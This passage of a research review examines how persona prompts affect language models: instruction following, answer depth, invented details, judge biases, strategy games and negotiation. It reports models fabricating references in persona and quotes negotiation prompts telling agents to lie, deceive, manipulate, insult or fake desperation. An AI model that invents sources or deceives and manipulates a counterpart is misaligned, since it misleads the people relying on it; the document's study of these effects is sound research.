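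Ji and colleagues see this as competition between the role, which encourages explanation, and the literal requirement, which describes the analyst well but can't be the whole cause. If models obeyed less because their answers became more expert, those that gained no depth should have stayed as obedient as before. Yet Llama-3.3-70B gained almost no depth and had the largest loss in obedience, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained none and still lost 17 points. Longer answers don't explain the loss either. A role cut the odds of meeting a requirement to about an eighth, and adjusting for answer length barely changed this (odds ratio 0.124 before adjustment, 0.127 after).

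The models' scores with a role are also oddly similar. The models met all the requirements in 75% to 89% of cases without a role, but in only 52% to 60% with one. A 4-billion-parameter model and Gemini 3 Flash ended up within eight points of each other, which may be partly due to the prompts they share rather than how each model plays an expert. Checking whether the same requests fail in every model would help test this.

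In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found some independent evidence of a loss in accuracy. They had seven models play fictional characters such as HAL 9000, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In character, the models were less accurate on another set of machine-checked requirements in most rounds of long conversations. However, the prompts also ordered the models to stay in character, and the loss was smaller in larger models. Among the four Qwen models that Ji and colleagues tested, the loss grew slightly with size.

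### Where the added depth comes from

The sepsis request is the best example of a role adding depth. Without the role, Qwen's answer was a generic prediction pipeline that would suit almost any disease. When the request included "as a data scientist", the answer covered how to handle the rarity of sepsis cases in the data and how to explain individual predictions to clinicians. It also warned that giving large amounts of fluid, the standard treatment for sepsis, can cause dangerous swelling in an injured brain. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

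Gains like this depended heavily on the model. Depth rose by 18 to 20 points in the Qwen family, 10.5 in Gemini 3 Flash and 7.7 in GPT-5.4, but hardly moved in Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Llama had the lowest depth score without a role, 1.99 out of 5, so a low starting score doesn't explain which models gained.

Answers written in a role were also longer. Across the Qwen models, the average gain in depth was 0.97 on the five-point scale, but only 0.46 among pairs of similar length and 0.36 after a statistical adjustment for length. The gain in procedural completeness, which measures whether a plan or code has all its parts, shrank from 0.69 to 0.21. More than half of each gain was associated with longer text. Part of the depth may come from ignoring instructions, since a model that exceeds a limit of eight sentences has more room to discuss trade-offs and unusual cases.

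The difference that remains after the adjustment is some of the best evidence for the elicitation hypothesis in written work, because the model could evidently produce the better answer but didn't by default. But the comparison is only between a role and no role, without an expert from the wrong field as a control. The phrase "as a data scientist" also indicates what kind of answer the user wants. A request for "methods suited to rare events, with clinical cautions" might have had the same effect without a persona.

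### Unsupported detail

Ji and colleagues report in their abstract that personas increase unsupported real-world detail, such as statistics, citations and names of institutions that have no basis in the conversation. In the most vivid case, the prompt requested a long medical case study of a patient, with references to images. Without a role, the model declined because the images did not exist. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the study, and over the following turns it added a journal article by "Smith" and "Doe" and the approval of a chief of orthotic engineering. The score for depth rose from 1.0 to 5.0, while the score for avoiding unsupported detail fell from 5.0 to 2.6. Both changes arose partly because the model answered instead of refusing, since a refusal contains neither expertise nor invented detail.

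The average changes were much smaller, at most 2.5 points. Six models got slightly worse at avoiding unsupported detail and two got slightly better. GPT-5.4's improvement was statistically significant, but the changes in the two largest Qwen models, a gain of 0.05 points and a loss of 0.67, could both be chance. Adjusting for length eliminated the Qwen family's average loss.

Two other results suggest more clearly that the role makes answers worse. When the judge compared both answers side by side on unsupported detail alone, it chose the answer with the role only 22% to 36% of the time in the six models with such comparisons. Judges from other companies also gave harsher scores than Qwen on the same 200 pairs. Qwen's scores showed a loss of 0.02 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.16 for GPT-5.4 and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

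Adjusting for length doesn't remove the problem for users, who still receive the longer answer and whatever it contains. Ji and colleagues treat length as part of the mechanism, since the role makes the model write more and a longer answer has more places for an invented figure. But the evidence supports a small average increase in unsupported detail, not a general tendency for expert personas to make things up. The judge also didn't look anything up, so some of the unsupported details may be true.

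### Does the judge reward the sound of expertise?

A single score can hide gains in some qualities and losses in others. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 synthetic questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question four times: with no role, with a generic expert role, with the role whose description was most similar to the question, and with a role that a second model picked from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced it.

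Compared with no role, the role from the shortlist raised depth from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy went from 4.05 to 4.01, and the average of all six qualities hardly changed, from 4.390 to 4.382. Choosing the role with a second model worked better than using similarity alone, which averaged 4.349, but did not beat having no role. The generic expert changed depth and clarity less than the more detailed roles.

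The effect of roles also depended on the type of question. Roles did slightly better on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs (an average of 4.40 against 4.38), but worse on requests for explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation (4.32 against 4.44). The answers gained depth, caveats, specialist terms and length, but not accuracy, which should also have risen if the roles had drawn out knowledge. Xiao and colleagues designed the role prompts to encourage professional terminology, and they warn that the judge may give higher scores for terminology and structure in themselves.

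Hu and colleagues found this mistake in a judge while building PRISM. They had Mistral-7B rate its own answers one at a time, and it rated the mathematician persona's answer above the plain one in 68 of 100 cases, although the independent judge scored the persona almost three points lower on mathematics. Mistral was rewarding long, step-by-step presentation. They switched that part of the system to side-by-side comparisons and required the persona to win in both orders. But their MT-Bench scores still come from a judge that rates each answer separately. Although that judge is a larger and better model, the gains in extraction and science could include some of the same bias.

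Presentation alone can have a large effect on how LLM judges rate an answer. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, and two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time. Llama and the two Gemini models favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was neutral on length and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers. A study that uses one judge may therefore measure that judge's preferences along with the effect of the persona.

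Claims of authority can also sway a judge. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 18 percentage points when the label "Expert" moved from one answer to the other. The persona studies hide such labels from the judge, but the judge can still see a claim of expertise in an answer that opens with "As an analyst". Citations can have the same effect. One test pair in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) contains a plain, correct statement that nothing happens to a phone left charging past 100%, and a false one that cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and LLM judges.

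Specialists who check an answer's substance can judge it separately from its style. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The human examiners praised the style and language of the models' written judgments, but found that some of them cited nonexistent statutes. None of the judgments was both logically sound and based on the right provisions. The experiment did not compare personas, but it shows that a model's professional writing can be much better in style than in substance.

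The best test of how much of the measured depth is style comes from Ji and colleagues, who had four judges score the same 200 pairs of answers from Qwen3.5-397B. All four rated the answers written with the role as more procedurally complete, by 0.49 to 0.63 points. The Qwen, Gemini and GPT judges also rated them 0.28 to 0.37 points higher for depth, but Claude Opus 4.8 rated them only 0.05 points higher. Correctness scores rose slightly with Qwen and Gemini as judges and fell slightly with GPT and Claude. The role therefore almost certainly adds components to the answers, but the gain in depth depends partly on the judge, and these scores do not show that the answers became more accurate.

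Three people also scored 100 of the pairs without knowing which answers came from a role. They agreed with the Qwen judge about as often as they agreed with one another, so the judge is unlikely to have misapplied the checklists. The checklists may still measure outward signs of expertise rather than expertise itself, and nobody checked the facts in the answers.

### What clinicians preferred

A comparison with clinicians suggests that the LLM judges may not have been too generous to expert personas in medicine. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gave medical language models the role of an emergency physician or nurse. Three clinicians then compared answers from these personas with answers given as a helpful assistant or with no persona. For each type of task, the study selected 25 cases in which all three LLM judges preferred the medical persona and 25 in which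 all three preferred the alternative, so clinicians who always agreed with the judges would choose the medical persona about half the time.

When judging the safety of advice to patients, the clinicians chose the medical persona's answer in 77.5% of the judgments in which they were at least 50% confident. They therefore liked the medical personas more than the LLM judges did, unless those judgments came mostly from one half of the cases. But the three clinicians also co-wrote the paper, and they were much less sure about quality of reasoning, reporting low confidence in 95.9% of those judgments.

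The same models also decided whether patients should stay home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department, a task that can be scored without a judge. The emergency roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 points on 1,466 patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, but lowered it by about 10 on 201 routine cases. The medical roles made the models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points, which could explain both results. This shift helps when most patients are in danger and hurts when few are, and it requires no additional medical knowledge.

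This shift matters more to the association hypothesis than the accuracy does, because the prompts named only a profession and still changed how readily a model chose the most urgent option. Adding a temperament had less predictable effects. When Abdullahi and colleagues described the physician as "bold" or "cautious", some models chose emergency care more often as the cautious physician, and others did so as the bold one.

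## Personas in a conquest board game and in agent tasks

Strategy games show whether a persona's choices work, because nearly every game has a winner. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) tested personas in PERIL, a game modeled loosely on the board game Risk. Players use armies to hold regions of a world map. On each turn, a player adds units, attacks neighbouring regions and moves units between the regions it holds. A player wins by occupying every region.

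### How a persona becomes play

A language model chose a set of numerical weights for each persona in advance, and a simple program, not the model, then played the whole game using those weights. Each weight ranges from 0 to 100, with a default of 5, and affects how likely one kind of move is, such as attacking when the attacker has at least twice as many units as the defender. The program lists the legal moves, scores them using the weights and picks one at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. One setting, PASS, controls how readily the player stops attacking, from 0 (always attacks) to 100 (never attacks).

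The personas came from Persona Hub, a collection of a billion short descriptions written by language models. GPT-4o-mini rated 175,000 of them on five features, including strategic thinking, military experience and appetite for risk. A search procedure then picked 50 personas whose ratings differed widely. They included a retired general, several genealogists, a toddler and a rare species of bird.

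Four models (GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3 8B and Mistral Small) turned the personas into weights by two methods. In the direct method, the model read the persona, the rules and the list of weights, and wrote a number for each weight. In the questionnaire method, the model answered questions about itself in character. One item was "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions." Answers ranged from very false (−2 points) to very true (+2), and a fixed key added the points to some weights and subtracted them from others. If *r* is a weight's points divided by the most it could have received, the published conversion is

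$$w = \begin{cases} \max(0,\ \lambda r/5 + 5) & r \le 0 \\ \min(100,\ 95\lambda r + 5) & r > 0 \end{cases}$$

with λ = 0.5. A weight that received half of its possible points would therefore rise from 5 to 28.75. The line for negative scores probably contains a misprint, because it can only lower a weight from 5 to 4.9. No weight could then be more than about 11 times another, yet Licato and colleagues report an average ratio of 52 for one pair of opposite weights.

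With the direct method, the model must work out what a nanny would do about an enemy region on a zone boundary. With the questionnaire, the model only describes the nanny's temperament, and the strategy comes from the key, which GPT-4 and the researchers prepared. Better play with the questionnaire is therefore partly due to the key.

### What the ratings measure

In each tournament, the 50 personas played 1,225 two-player games over 49 rounds, with opponents chosen at random. Licato and colleagues rated the personas with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft Research developed to match players on Xbox Live. TrueSkill gives each player an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ, which usually start at 25 and 8.3. After a game, the winner's μ rises and the loser's falls, and the change is larger when the result is surprising or the player's σ is high. The margin of victory doesn't matter. As σ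 shrinks, each new game changes the rating less, so the order of the games can affect the final ranking.

The gap between two ratings implies a chance of winning:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β is how much a player's performance varies from game to game, usually set to half the starting σ. With that setting and little remaining uncertainty about the ratings, a player rated 3 points higher than an opponent wins about 69% of games, and one rated 9 points higher wins about 94%.

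Luck also affects the ratings. A player with an even chance in every game would win 18 to 31 of its 49 games about 95% of the time. Among 50 equal players, two or three would probably fall outside that range.

### Which personas won

With GPT-4o and the questionnaire, the personas in the first tournament mostly ranked as one would expect. A geopolitical strategist came first with a rating of 28.1, and a retired CIA officer came fourth. A struggling high school student finished in the bottom five, and a young child laughing at a street performer came last at 18.6. But a person who can't throw things away also finished in the top five.

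The table shows rank correlations between the final ratings and GPT-4o-mini's earlier scores for strategic thinking. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means no relationship.

| Model choosing the weights | Questionnaire | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.40 to 0.49 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.25 to 0.57 | 0.09 to 0.35 |
| Mistral Small | 0.24 to 0.44 | 0.00 to 0.26 |
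| Llama 3 8B | 0.21 to 0.39 | −0.06 to 0.11 |

Nine of the 14 questionnaire correlations were statistically significant, compared with one of the 14 direct correlations. The laughing child finished in the bottom five in 12 of the 13 published questionnaire rankings, so some of the differences hold across models.

The nanny's results suggest that a single tournament's ranking is unreliable. In one tournament with Mistral Small's direct weights, a nanny who looks after a widower's children scored 31.4, the highest rating in any published list, while a retired general scored 28.5. At face value, those ratings mean the nanny would beat the general in about two games out of three. In a rerun, the general scored 28.1 and the nanny 27.7. With Llama 4, the nanny came first in a questionnaire tournament and second to last in a direct one.

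The direct method could also produce very different weights for the same persona. With the first set of weights Llama 3 produced for a newly promoted Nigerian major general, the persona finished fifth with 28.2. With the second set, it came last with 16.1. It did almost as badly when that tournament was repeated, so the second set was evidently poor.

This helps explain why GPT-4o's direct rankings were more repeatable than its questionnaire rankings, with a correlation between tournaments of 0.52 compared with 0.28, even though the direct rankings had almost no relationship to strategic thinking. Some sets of direct weights were consistently better than others, for reasons that had little to do with the character. In the questionnaire tournaments, luck determined much of the order. If two rankings of the same players correlate at only 0.28, no trait could be expected to correlate with either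 ranking at more than roughly √0.28, or 0.53. Strategic thinking reached 0.49 and 0.40, so it may account for most of the stable differences between those players, though 50 players are too few for a precise estimate.

The questionnaire ratings therefore track a persona's apparent strategic skill on average, but a single placing is weak evidence of it. The ratings also don't show that a strategist persona improves on a model's normal play, because every player in the tournaments had a persona. Testing the elicitation hypothesis would require a no-persona baseline, such as a player whose weights the same model chose without being given a character.

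### Playing aggressively and playing well

Licato and colleagues found that personas with higher scores for strategic thinking tended to have lower PASS settings in all seven sets of questionnaire weights, with correlations from −0.23 to −0.56. Military experience had a similar relationship to PASS. The strategists and officers who did well were therefore probably more willing to keep attacking, though Licato and colleagues don't report how often each persona attacked.

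The rules of PERIL offer a simpler explanation for this than the association hypothesis does. A player can win only by taking every region, and a game that lasts more than 250 turns counts as a loss for both sides. The game has no treaties and doesn't reward peace, so a strategist who understands the goal should attack often. Capturing a region is a legal move against another program, and there is no one to deceive, so we can't infer ruthlessness from a low PASS setting.

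Aggression alone also doesn't explain who won. Personas with a high appetite for risk did not have significantly lower PASS settings in any questionnaire set, and they rarely earned better ratings. Strategic personas seem to have been more selective. In GPT-4o's questionnaire weights, they gave less priority to attacking when outnumbered (a correlation of −0.52), but also less to attacking with a two-to-one advantage (−0.64). The difference between attacking and winning is clearer in Llama 4's direct weights, where strategic personas again had much lower PASS settings (−0.57 and −0.48), but only one of the four correlations between strategic thinking and final rating was significant.

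A better test would give players a goal that attacking makes harder to reach. A skilled player should then attack less, while a player that prefers conquest would keep attacking. The PERIL software allows missions other than world domination, but Licato and colleagues gave every player the same mission to keep the comparison simple.

In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and then move armies around Europe, players can attack, threaten and break promises separately, so researchers can distinguish more finely between kinds of aggression. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, found that models often wasted turns by ordering their units to stay put. They rewrote the prompt in three steps, ending with the line "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards". The share of Mistral Small's orders that kept units in place fell from 58.9% to 24.1%,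 and the number of games won by Devstral Small, another small model, rose from 3 out of 10 to 9. But the new prompts also explained how to support an attack and gave more examples, and the models' moves succeeded more often. The improvement came from some mixture of aggression and better instruction, in a game that players win by capturing territory.

When Duffy and colleagues measured aggression in four models' messages, they found that no one style worked better than the others. The two strongest models in their main comparison were o3 and Kimi-K2. o3 stayed on good terms with other players even when it had a large army, while Kimi-K2 was much less popular. A model can evidently succeed in Diplomacy without being openly hostile, although a friendly player may still be planning a betrayal.

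### Irrelevant roles in agent tasks

An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, for example by typing commands or searching a shop. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, gave agents 23 personas based on gender, race or origin, religion and profession. Most were irrelevant to the tasks, much like the names and favourite colours in the question-answering tests. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, did household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), bought products to a customer's specifications (WebShop), played a card game, ran commands on a computer and queried databases.

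The largest reported drop was 26.2 percentage points, when DeepSeek-V3 played the card game as someone "from Africa". Its score fell from 71.2 to 45.0, which is a loss of more than a third. The card game scores for race and origin were:

| Persona | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
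| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

Cao and colleagues attribute such changes to social stereotypes in the models. The table doesn't fit that explanation well, because the white persona had the highest score of the six in DeepSeek-V3 and the lowest in Qwen3-235B. Of the 18 persona scores, 17 are below the baseline, which may be due to the text that introduced the persona. That text was a user message beginning "From now on, you are a" and a ready-made reply in which the assistant offered to answer questions. The baseline had neither message, so the study can't separate the effect of an Asian or African persona from the effect of starting the game after an unrelated exchange. A neutral introduction of the same form would have been a better control.

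Another concern is that the card-game test may have been small. The game comes from *AgentBench* (2023), whose standard test set has only 20 games. If Cao and colleagues used that set, each game was worth up to 5 points, and the 26-point drop could come from about five or six games. That drop was also the worst result among dozens of combinations of persona and model. Their household scores are consistent with the standard set of 50 tasks, which would mean GPT-4o-mini completed about 26 tasks without a persona, 23 as a man and 28 as a woman. Cao and colleagues interpret the five-task difference between the man and woman personas as a stereotype about housework. Scores on the larger computer and database tests mostly changed by a few points or less, and some rose. DeepSeek-V3's score on computer commands, for example, rose from 31.9% to 38.2% with the Black persona.

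Even if the large drops are real, they are changes in performance, not in motive. In the card game, the agent commands a team of fish against one controlled by a fixed program. It could score lower because it attacked too little, attacked the wrong fish, misread the rules or wrote its move in the wrong format. Among the older models that *AgentBench* tested, 38.5% of card games ended because of invalid formatting. Cao and colleagues report only the final scores, so readers can't tell which of these causes lowered them.

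The other tasks have the same limitation. An agent that buys the wrong shoes may have misunderstood the request, and its score would not be evidence that it wanted to cheat the customer. To detect a change in motive, researchers would have to add a tempting dishonest option to the shop, such as a commission for recommending a worse product, and record whether the agent took it when it could still find the right product.

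## Warm, dominant and aggressive negotiators

Bargaining gives a fuller record of conduct than a board game does. A negotiator can hold firm on price, insult the other side or invent a rival offer, and researchers can find each in the messages and compare it with the final deal. The results also have practical value for companies such as Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, which, according to MIT Sloan (2026), already use AI agents to handle supplier deals.

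### The MIT competition

In the largest experiment, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people through LinkedIn and negotiation courses to write prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. The researchers added standard instructions for the exercise to each prompt, including a reminder that the agent could walk away. The agents then competed in a round-robin tournament of about 120,000 negotiations.

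In one scenario, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of a chair, so every dollar one side gained was a dollar the other lost. In the other two, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter negotiated with a job candidate, each over several issues. When two sides care about different issues, both can gain if each concedes what matters less to it.

GPT-4.5 read each prompt and scored it from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasized warmth, and again for how much it emphasized dominance. One of the researchers rated some of the prompts independently as a check. Vaccaro and colleagues then estimated how the scores related to the results. If $Y_{ij}$ is the outcome for agent *i* in negotiation *j*, such as the points it earned, the model is

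$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{warmth}_i + \beta_2\,\text{dominance}_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The coefficient β₁ is the average change in the outcome for each extra point of warmth among prompts with the same dominance score, and β₂ is the average change for each extra point of dominance among prompts with the same warmth score. Whether the agents reached a deal is a yes-or-no outcome, so for it the right-hand side without the error term predicts the log-odds of a deal, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of a deal.

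| Outcome | Per point of warmth | Per point of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of a deal, chair | +0.008* | +0.0001 |
| Log-odds of a deal, several issues | +0.007* | +0.0004 |
| Value claimed, chair, all negotiations | +0.049 | +0.051 |
| Value claimed, chair, deals only | −0.035 | +0.067 |
| Own points, several issues, all negotiations | +2.592* | +0.287 |
| Own points, several issues, deals only | −0.606* | +0.411* |
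| Joint value, several issues, all negotiations | +5.471* | +0.323 |
| Joint value, several issues, deals only | +0.012 | −0.113* |

Asterisks mark coefficients that differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

Warm agents reached more deals. In the multi-issue scenarios, the estimates imply that raising a prompt's warmth from 0 to 100, with dominance at zero, would raise the chance of a deal from about 57% to 73%. The same change would add about 260 points to an average score of roughly 1,200. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, it would lower the agent's score by about 60 points, from a base of about 1,800. Warm agents therefore scored higher overall because they reached more deals, even though they accepted slightly worse terms.

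Dominance had almost no relationship with the chance of a deal. Among completed multi-issue deals, the most dominant agents earned about 40 points more than the least dominant. They also created slightly less joint value, by about 11 points out of 4,300. In the chair negotiation, neither warmth nor dominance was significantly related to the value claimed, so the evidence that warm agents claim less and dominant agents claim more comes entirely from multi-issue bargaining.

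The full results, covering more than 180,000 negotiations, later appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Vaccaro as saying that cold or ruthless agents "tended to perform worse", although many participants had expected a ruthless agent to win.

### When warmth pays

The competition's two main results are easier to reconcile with a simple formula. If failed talks pay nothing, an agent's expected payoff is the chance of a deal multiplied by the value of a deal:

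$$E = p \times v$$

In an invented example, a warm agent closes 75% of its negotiations and earns 1,700 points per deal, while a hard bargainer closes 55% and earns 1,900. The warm agent's expected score per negotiation is 0.75 × 1,700 = 1,275 points, and the hard bargainer's is 0.55 × 1,900 = 1,045. The hard bargainer earns more per deal but has a lower expected score because it closes fewer deals.

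Real negotiators usually have something to fall back on, such as another supplier. If the fallback is worth *b*, the formula becomes

$$E = pv + (1 - p)b$$

In the same example, the two agents do equally well when the fallback, *b*, is worth 1,150 points. Above that, the hard bargainer does better because it loses little when talks fail. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organizers, told Walsh that warmth may also matter less when the other side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating however badly it is treated.

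Aggressive proposals can also be profitable when a trader has many chances to try again. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same multiplayer trading games. The statistical agents earned the most, making aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. These agents had no persona, so their aggression can only have come from calculating what would be profitable.

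### Why the competition can't isolate a trait

The competition was large enough to produce precise averages, but they can't establish that warmth caused the outcomes, because Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth to prompts at random. They compared prompts written by different people, and a warm prompt can differ from a cold one in many other ways. Participants' negotiating experience also varied, and negotiation courses often teach students to build rapport. If experienced negotiators wrote warmer prompts and also gave better tactical advice, the regression's estimate for warmth would include some of the benefit of that advice.

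There are also far fewer prompts than negotiations. Each scenario contributed 41,209 negotiations, which is 203 × 203, so 203 prompts probably took part. Running more negotiations between the same prompts would measure each prompt more accurately but would not separate warmth from whatever else the warm prompts had in common. The researchers did adjust their standard errors for repeated appearances by the same agents.

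The sample prompts show that agents' instructions can differ in more than warmth and dominance. One prompt, called "Loser", only told the agent to be the worst negotiator possible. It scored 0 for both traits, so its bad results would count against cold agents. "Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. It covered active listening but also told the agent to open with an extreme offer, to check whether it wanted the price to rise or fall, and to reject any deal worse than its fallback. A small model that sometimes argues against its own interests could gain more from those reminders than from the empathy.

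The dominance score also mixes assertiveness with ruthlessness. "The Art of the Deal" scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth, and included the line "You lie, deceive, and manipulate to win at all costs." A prompt that only told the agent to hold firm on price could also score high for dominance, and the regression would treat them alike. A high warmth score doesn't rule out manipulation either. "Mr. Nice Guy" scored 95 for warmth, but it told the agent to appear selfless and then, at the right moment, offer $0.

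*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes a solution to the problem of uncontrolled prompts. In this method, called personality engineering, researchers set the agents' traits themselves, for example warmth and dominance each at 50 out of 100. They can then change one trait in small steps while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. They can also pair every type of agent with every type of counterpart, and repeat the whole design with different fallbacks. Before trusting the results, they would use questionnaires, human ratings and message analysis to check that the agents behaved as assigned.

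The article is a research plan and reports no new negotiations. Vaccaro and Curhan warn that the scale may be uneven, since raising warmth from 60 to 70 may change behavior more or less than raising it from 70 to 80, and that results may differ between models. They also leave open whether Machiavellianism is just high dominance with low warmth or something those two dimensions miss. Neither dimension measures skill, even though competence, like warmth, is one of the main dimensions on which people judge one another.

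The GPT-4o-mini results may also not apply to newer models. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business students in scenarios from an MBA negotiation course. A model that bargains this well by default may benefit less from a prompt than GPT-4o-mini did, and may respond differently to a hostile counterpart.

### Smaller experiments in which aggression won

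Several smaller studies assigned the personas, and aggressive characters did better in some of them, mainly because of how each game treated a failed negotiation.

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, early 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform for bargaining games between models. In its version of the ultimatum game, one player holds $100 and the two can exchange several proposals for dividing it. If they never agree, both get nothing. GPT-4 played both sides, and only the second player received a persona. With the "cunning" persona, it had instructions to be sly, humiliate the opponent "as much as possible" and insult them. With the "desperate" persona, it had instructions to fake desperation and beg. The researchers ran 80 games for each pairing.

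Without a persona, the second player almost never got more than half the money. The cunning player did so in 82% of the games that had a winner. In one game, it refused an even split, mocked its opponent's negotiating skills, demanded at least $70 and eventually received $65. But its average payoff was about $49, almost the same as without a persona. The win rate excluded ties, which included games where neither side got anything. If the cunning player averaged $65 per deal, a payoff of $49 would mean about a quarter of its games ended with no deal.

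Faking desperation was a better tactic, raising payoffs by up to 20% against an ordinary GPT-4, according to Bianchi and colleagues. The desperate and cunning personas both raised the win rate in a resource-trading game and a price negotiation. However, each persona had essentially one wording, and the cunning one combined slyness with insults, so the games can't show which of these traits won the better splits.

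Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, gave GPT-4 Turbo ten personas, one high and one low in each of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The personas played 1,000 games in which two players had six rounds to divide $100, and 500 games in which they divided apples, bananas and crepes. One player valued apples at $3 and crepes at $1, and the other had the opposite values, so both could benefit from a trade.

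The persona with low agreeableness behaved much as the MIT results would predict for a cold negotiator. Its description included the words "stretches truth", "aggressive" and "competitive". In the $100 game, it failed to reach a deal more often than most personas, but did very well when it reached one. Against the highly agreeable persona, it averaged $67 when it made the opening offer and $59 when it responded. It never reached a deal with the highly conscientious persona, the closed-minded one or another copy of itself. The more accommodating personas earned the most on average across all games, including those that ended without a deal.

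Its advantage shrank when there were several goods to divide. Players reached agreement in 89.0% of those games, compared with 64.3% of the $100 games, and the agreeable persona could use differences in how the players valued the goods to find deals that were good for both sides. The head-to-head results are imprecise because each ordered pair of personas played only ten $100 games and five games with several goods. As in the PERIL tournaments, no agent played without a persona. The instructions may also have made all the agents tougher, because the sample turn showed a player keeping $75 and describing its plan to lowball the opponent.

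Aggression worked best in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025). Six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, played 1,737 rounds of a buying and selling game using seven personas, including a control with no particular personality. The item cost the seller 40 units of play money and was worth at most 60 to the buyer. The seller won if the price was above 50, and the buyer won if it was below.

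| Persona | Average price as seller | Wins as seller | Average price as buyer | Wins as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 47.5 | 33% | 51.0 | 48% |
| Competitive | 56.0 | 65% | 46.4 | 63% |
| Cunning | 55.1 | 64% | 47.0 | 62% |
| Selfish | 51.6 | 51% | 49.0 | 55% |
| Desperate | 47.5 | 44% | 46.7 | 61% |
| Cooperative | 43.9 | 16% | 52.4 | 42% |
| Altruistic | 43.6 | 15% | 52.3 | 44% |

Sellers want a high price and buyers a low one. The competitive and cunning personas beat the control in both roles. With about 250 games per persona in each role, the differences from the control are too large to be chance. Jeon and colleagues wrote three versions of each persona.

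The competitive persona did so well because its aggression rarely prevented a deal. Only 5.5% of rounds ended in a draw, which included every failure to agree. In the MIT competition, by contrast, about 32% of negotiations over the chair ended without a deal. When nearly every negotiation ends in a deal, *p* is close to 1 for everyone and the payoff depends almost entirely on *v*, where a hard bargainer has the advantage.

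Deals were this common partly because some models played badly. As a seller, Gemini 1.5 Flash won 16 of its 294 games and drew 16, with an average price of 40.07, which implies that its losing deals averaged less than 40, below its cost. An opponent that sells at a loss instead of walking away makes aggression look more effective than it would be against a competent negotiator.

### A persona given as a picture

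The personas described so far stated the temperament the researchers wanted. In *Kiss up, Kick down*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would infer temperament from a character's appearance. They generated 5,185 pictures of fantasy characters and had GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku rate how aggressive each looked, from 1 to 7. The models' ratings correlated closely with the average rating from ten people (0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Haiku). Weapons, bared teeth and covered faces raised the ratings, while smiles lowered them.

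Each model then played the ultimatum game as the character in a picture. Sun and colleagues define an "offer" as the amount out of $100 that the model proposes to keep, so a larger offer is greedier. In many other studies, an offer is the share that goes to the other player.

Offers rose with the character's apparent aggressiveness, by $0.86 per step of the scale for GPT-4o and $1.66 for Haiku. Between the mildest and most threatening characters, that amounts to about $5 for GPT-4o and $10 for Haiku. Greedy offers carried no risk in this part of the experiment because the other player was a script that accepted every proposal.

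When two copies of GPT-4o played each other and could see both pictures, each proposed to keep less against a higher-rated opponent. A character rated 7 proposed to keep $68.90 against a character rated 1 and $63.77 against another 7. A character rated 1 proposed to keep $57.11 against another 1 and $51.77 against a 7. Haiku's proposals depended only on its own picture until a rejection, after which the opponent's picture also had some effect.

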